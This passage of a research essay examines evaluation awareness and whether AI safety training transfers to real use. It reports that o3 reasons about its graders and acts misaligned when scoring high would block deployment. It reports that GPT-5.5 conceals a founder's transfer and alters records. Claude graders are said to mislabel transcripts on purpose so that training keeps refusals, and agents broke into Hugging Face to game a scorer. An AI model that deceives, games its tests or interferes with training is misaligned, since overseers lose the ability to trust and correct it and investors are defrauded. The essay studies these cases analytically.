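*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between two reasons a model may behave differently when there are signs of a test. Training may have overfitted the model to regularities in evaluations, which is an ordinary failure to generalize. Or the model may use the signs strategically to pursue different objectives in different contexts. Such overfitting is close to a coverage gap, while strategic use is close to a wrongly learned value.

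Models may also suspect a test mainly in the conflict cases. In one of the anti-scheming evaluations, the model learns that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. OpenAI also ran a reversed version, in which scoring below the threshold blocks deployment. During o3's training, reasoning about being evaluated rose significantly only in the version that gave the model a reason to underperform. If the office assistant likewise suspected a test mainly when nobody seemed to be reading, that suspicion alone would make it leak less in unread email. Comparing unread with reviewed email would then underestimate the proxy's influence.

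At least one commercial model seems to have scored better because it recognised that it was being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios close to the test, never blackmailed anyone in the original blackmail evaluation. Lynch and colleagues report that the rate rose to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. That is still far below the rates of some earlier Claude models, so recognising the test probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Suppressing unrelated representations by the same amount would show whether the intervention itself disrupts safe behaviour.

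### Awareness that a model doesn't state

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognizing a test, saying that it does, and acting on that recognition, which can be conflated in a single awareness rate.

OpenAI's follow-up traced o3's stated awareness of being tested to reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. During that stage, which included no alignment environments, the share of alignment-test runs in which o3 stated this awareness still rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The follow-up also measured a broader habit that the researchers call metagaming, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight outside the scenario's story.

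Between a late stage of capability training and release, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. These changes come from o3's ordinary training, not the anti-scheming experiment. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about grading, and the researchers are still trying to tell which. In the test where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent, so a model that thinks about its grader doesn't always behave better.

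Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of test awareness in the internal activity of six open-weight models. Their probe, a simple measurement of that activity, distinguished benchmark questions from real users' messages better than chance in every model. At most 6.1 percent of any model's responses showed even a weak sign that the model thought it was being tested, and the probe barely predicted which responses these were. A strong correlation would be hard to find with so few such responses, and the probe may partly detect the style of benchmark questions. But when the researchers shifted the internal activity towards the pattern found for benchmark questions, three of the four models they tried stated more often that they thought they were being tested, so the probe does seem to detect something relevant.

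Results on how much stated awareness matters also conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed statements about being tested in open-weight reasoning models, and found at most small effects on the models' answers. The paper also cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely, even when they never mention a test. So the effect in o3 may not hold for other models, and even where the statements have little effect, silently recognizing a test could have a larger one.

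### A harm the model seems to have missed

In their summer 2026 case studies, Lynch and colleagues asked whether each model had failed to recognize a harm or had recognized it and gone ahead. They considered the model's written reasoning, the alternatives it had, and its behaviour in similar runs.

In one simulation, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, an invented founder who is closing his company. At his request, it tells the investors that $180,000 is left to distribute. It then reads files that show a $35,000 transfer to Marcus and a lawyer's instruction to send no notice until she approves the figure. When an investor questions the amount, the model drafts a reply that leaves out the transfer. It later deletes the transfer from a spreadsheet because Marcus calls the entry outdated. It refuses only when he asks it to rewrite the board minutes to suggest that the board approved the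 payment.

Lynch and colleagues think the model failed to detect the harm, because it never wrote that it was helping to hide fraud. In a similar run, it found that the notice would understate the company's assets and refused to send it. In another, it found stronger evidence and warned the investors itself, although Marcus had told it to stop acting. Overall, it tampered with company records in 13 of 20 runs.

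This inconsistency fits a gap in training coverage. The model's refusals seem to have depended on which evidence it found and how openly Marcus stated his purpose. The request to falsify minutes was also the one most like a harmful chat request.

However, the model's failure to mention the harm is weak evidence that it didn't notice it. *SchemeArena* (2026) found that agents sometimes make suspicious tool calls or covertly edit files without any matching reasoning, or describe these actions as routine progress. GPT-5.5 could also have learned to please the user unless a request is blatantly wrong. If so, it would have had little reason to think about fraud. Researchers could copy the conversation up to just before the spreadsheet edit and ask the model what the edit would lead an investor to wrongly believe. A good answer would show that the model could work out the harm, but not that it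 had done so before making the edit.

Different models can fail in the same way for different reasons. Given the same scenario, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that the situation was a "red flag" and that it might be covering something up, but it still sent the notices.

### A conflict the model recognized

In another case, Lynch and colleagues had models grade 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help maintain a surveillance system. The grader only had to say whether Sonnet 4.6 had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers changed what the prompt said about how the labels would be used.

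| Grader | Wrong labels when "non-compliant" transcripts train refusals away | Wrong labels with no stated consequence | Wrong labels when "compliant" transcripts serve as the negative examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% | 3.3% |

The transcripts and correct answers stayed the same, so misreading can't explain the large differences within each row. In their reasoning, the Claude graders often acknowledged the refusal, then objected that the correct label would teach future models not to refuse. This stated reason is much more credible because the experiment supports it.

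A consistent aim of protecting refusals of harmful work explains these results better than a missing habit does. That aim isn't obviously a wrong value, since Anthropic wants Claude to refuse some harmful work. The fault may be that the graders put protecting refusals above labelling accurately and not interfering with training. Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels, but this doesn't show that they grade more honestly in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about behaviour that Claude models tend to consider morally important.

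A gap in training coverage may also have contributed. Declining to label was acceptable, and a stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6 to 6.7 percent, mostly because it began to decline. A model with more practice at declining such tasks might have declined from the start. But the lack of an acceptable alternative can't explain all the wrong labels. Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7 percent of calls when it had an explicit option to decline, compared with at most 3.3 percent when the consequence was reversed.

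If a model fails to recognize a harm, that is consistent with a coverage gap, and if it recognizes harm but excuses it by the same aim in many situations, that is consistent with a wrong value. Both inferences are uncertain. A model with a narrow value may miss a harm because that value gives it no reason to look for one. A model with a coverage gap may know from pretraining that an action is harmful but not have been trained how to respond. A model's written reasons may also be incomplete, or may rationalize a choice it would have made anyway.

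### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left a large record of their reasoning. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, concludes in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks that were often impossible. The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them.

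The agents knew they were being evaluated, so awareness of a test doesn't always make a model safer. Their motives are consistent with a learned proxy such as "get a passing score", but also with safety training that included too few cases of many agents working together under pressure. METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour. The incident had no comparison condition, such as the same agents with solvable tasks or without messages from other agents, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to classify the motives and didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

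### Safeguards for transfer experiments

Realistic settings make an agent less likely to recognize a test, but *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness in open-weight models depends more on whether the task is plausible than on whether the scenario is realistic. For the office assistant, this suggests that giving the supplier a believable reason to need the client list would help more than making the email program lifelike.

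Researchers should also report test awareness next to every safety rate, for each environment, before and after training. Recording what kind of test the model suspects also helps. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes statements that the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions from statements that the user is testing its boundaries. In Qwen3-32B, compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when the model thought the user was testing its ability.

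Leaving out the runs in which a model says it suspects a test isn't enough, because a model can suspect one without saying so. Hobbhahn asks how far researchers can trust the other 80 percent of runs when 20 percent mention a test. Suppose the office assistant does 1,000 unread jobs. It says it suspects a test in 200, suspects one silently in 400, and suspects nothing in the other 400. If it leaks in 55 percent of the jobs in which it suspects nothing and never leaks in the rest, it leaks in 220, or 22 percent of the total. Leaving out the 200 in which it states its suspicion raises the rate only to 27.5 percent, half the rate when it suspects nothing.

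Comparing runs with and without stated awareness also introduces selection bias, because the two groups may contain different scenarios. In the invented example below, strongly tempting scenarios look more like tests, and awareness has no effect on leaks.

| Scenario | Leaks in runs that mention a test | Leaks in runs that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Strong temptation | 32 of 80 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
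| Mild temptation | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All runs | 34 of 100 (34%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

Going by the totals, awareness appears to double the leak rate. In a real experiment, the same bias could hide a protective effect. Comparing runs within one scenario reduces the bias but requires many runs. In the AI research project described earlier, Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro committed covert sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible evaluation and 4 of the 8 where it didn't. That is too few runs to show an effect in either direction.

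Editing the reasoning, as Schoen and colleagues did, removes the selection bias because researchers decide which runs contain the statement. It can't remove recognition that the model never writes down. Suppressing internal representations may reduce some of that recognition, but strong interventions can damage a model, and Heidari and colleagues found that some produced empty responses. Researchers should apply the same intervention to the model before and after safety training and check that both versions can still do the task. If the trained version remains much safer when neither shows signs of recognizing the test, the improvement is more likely to be real transfer.
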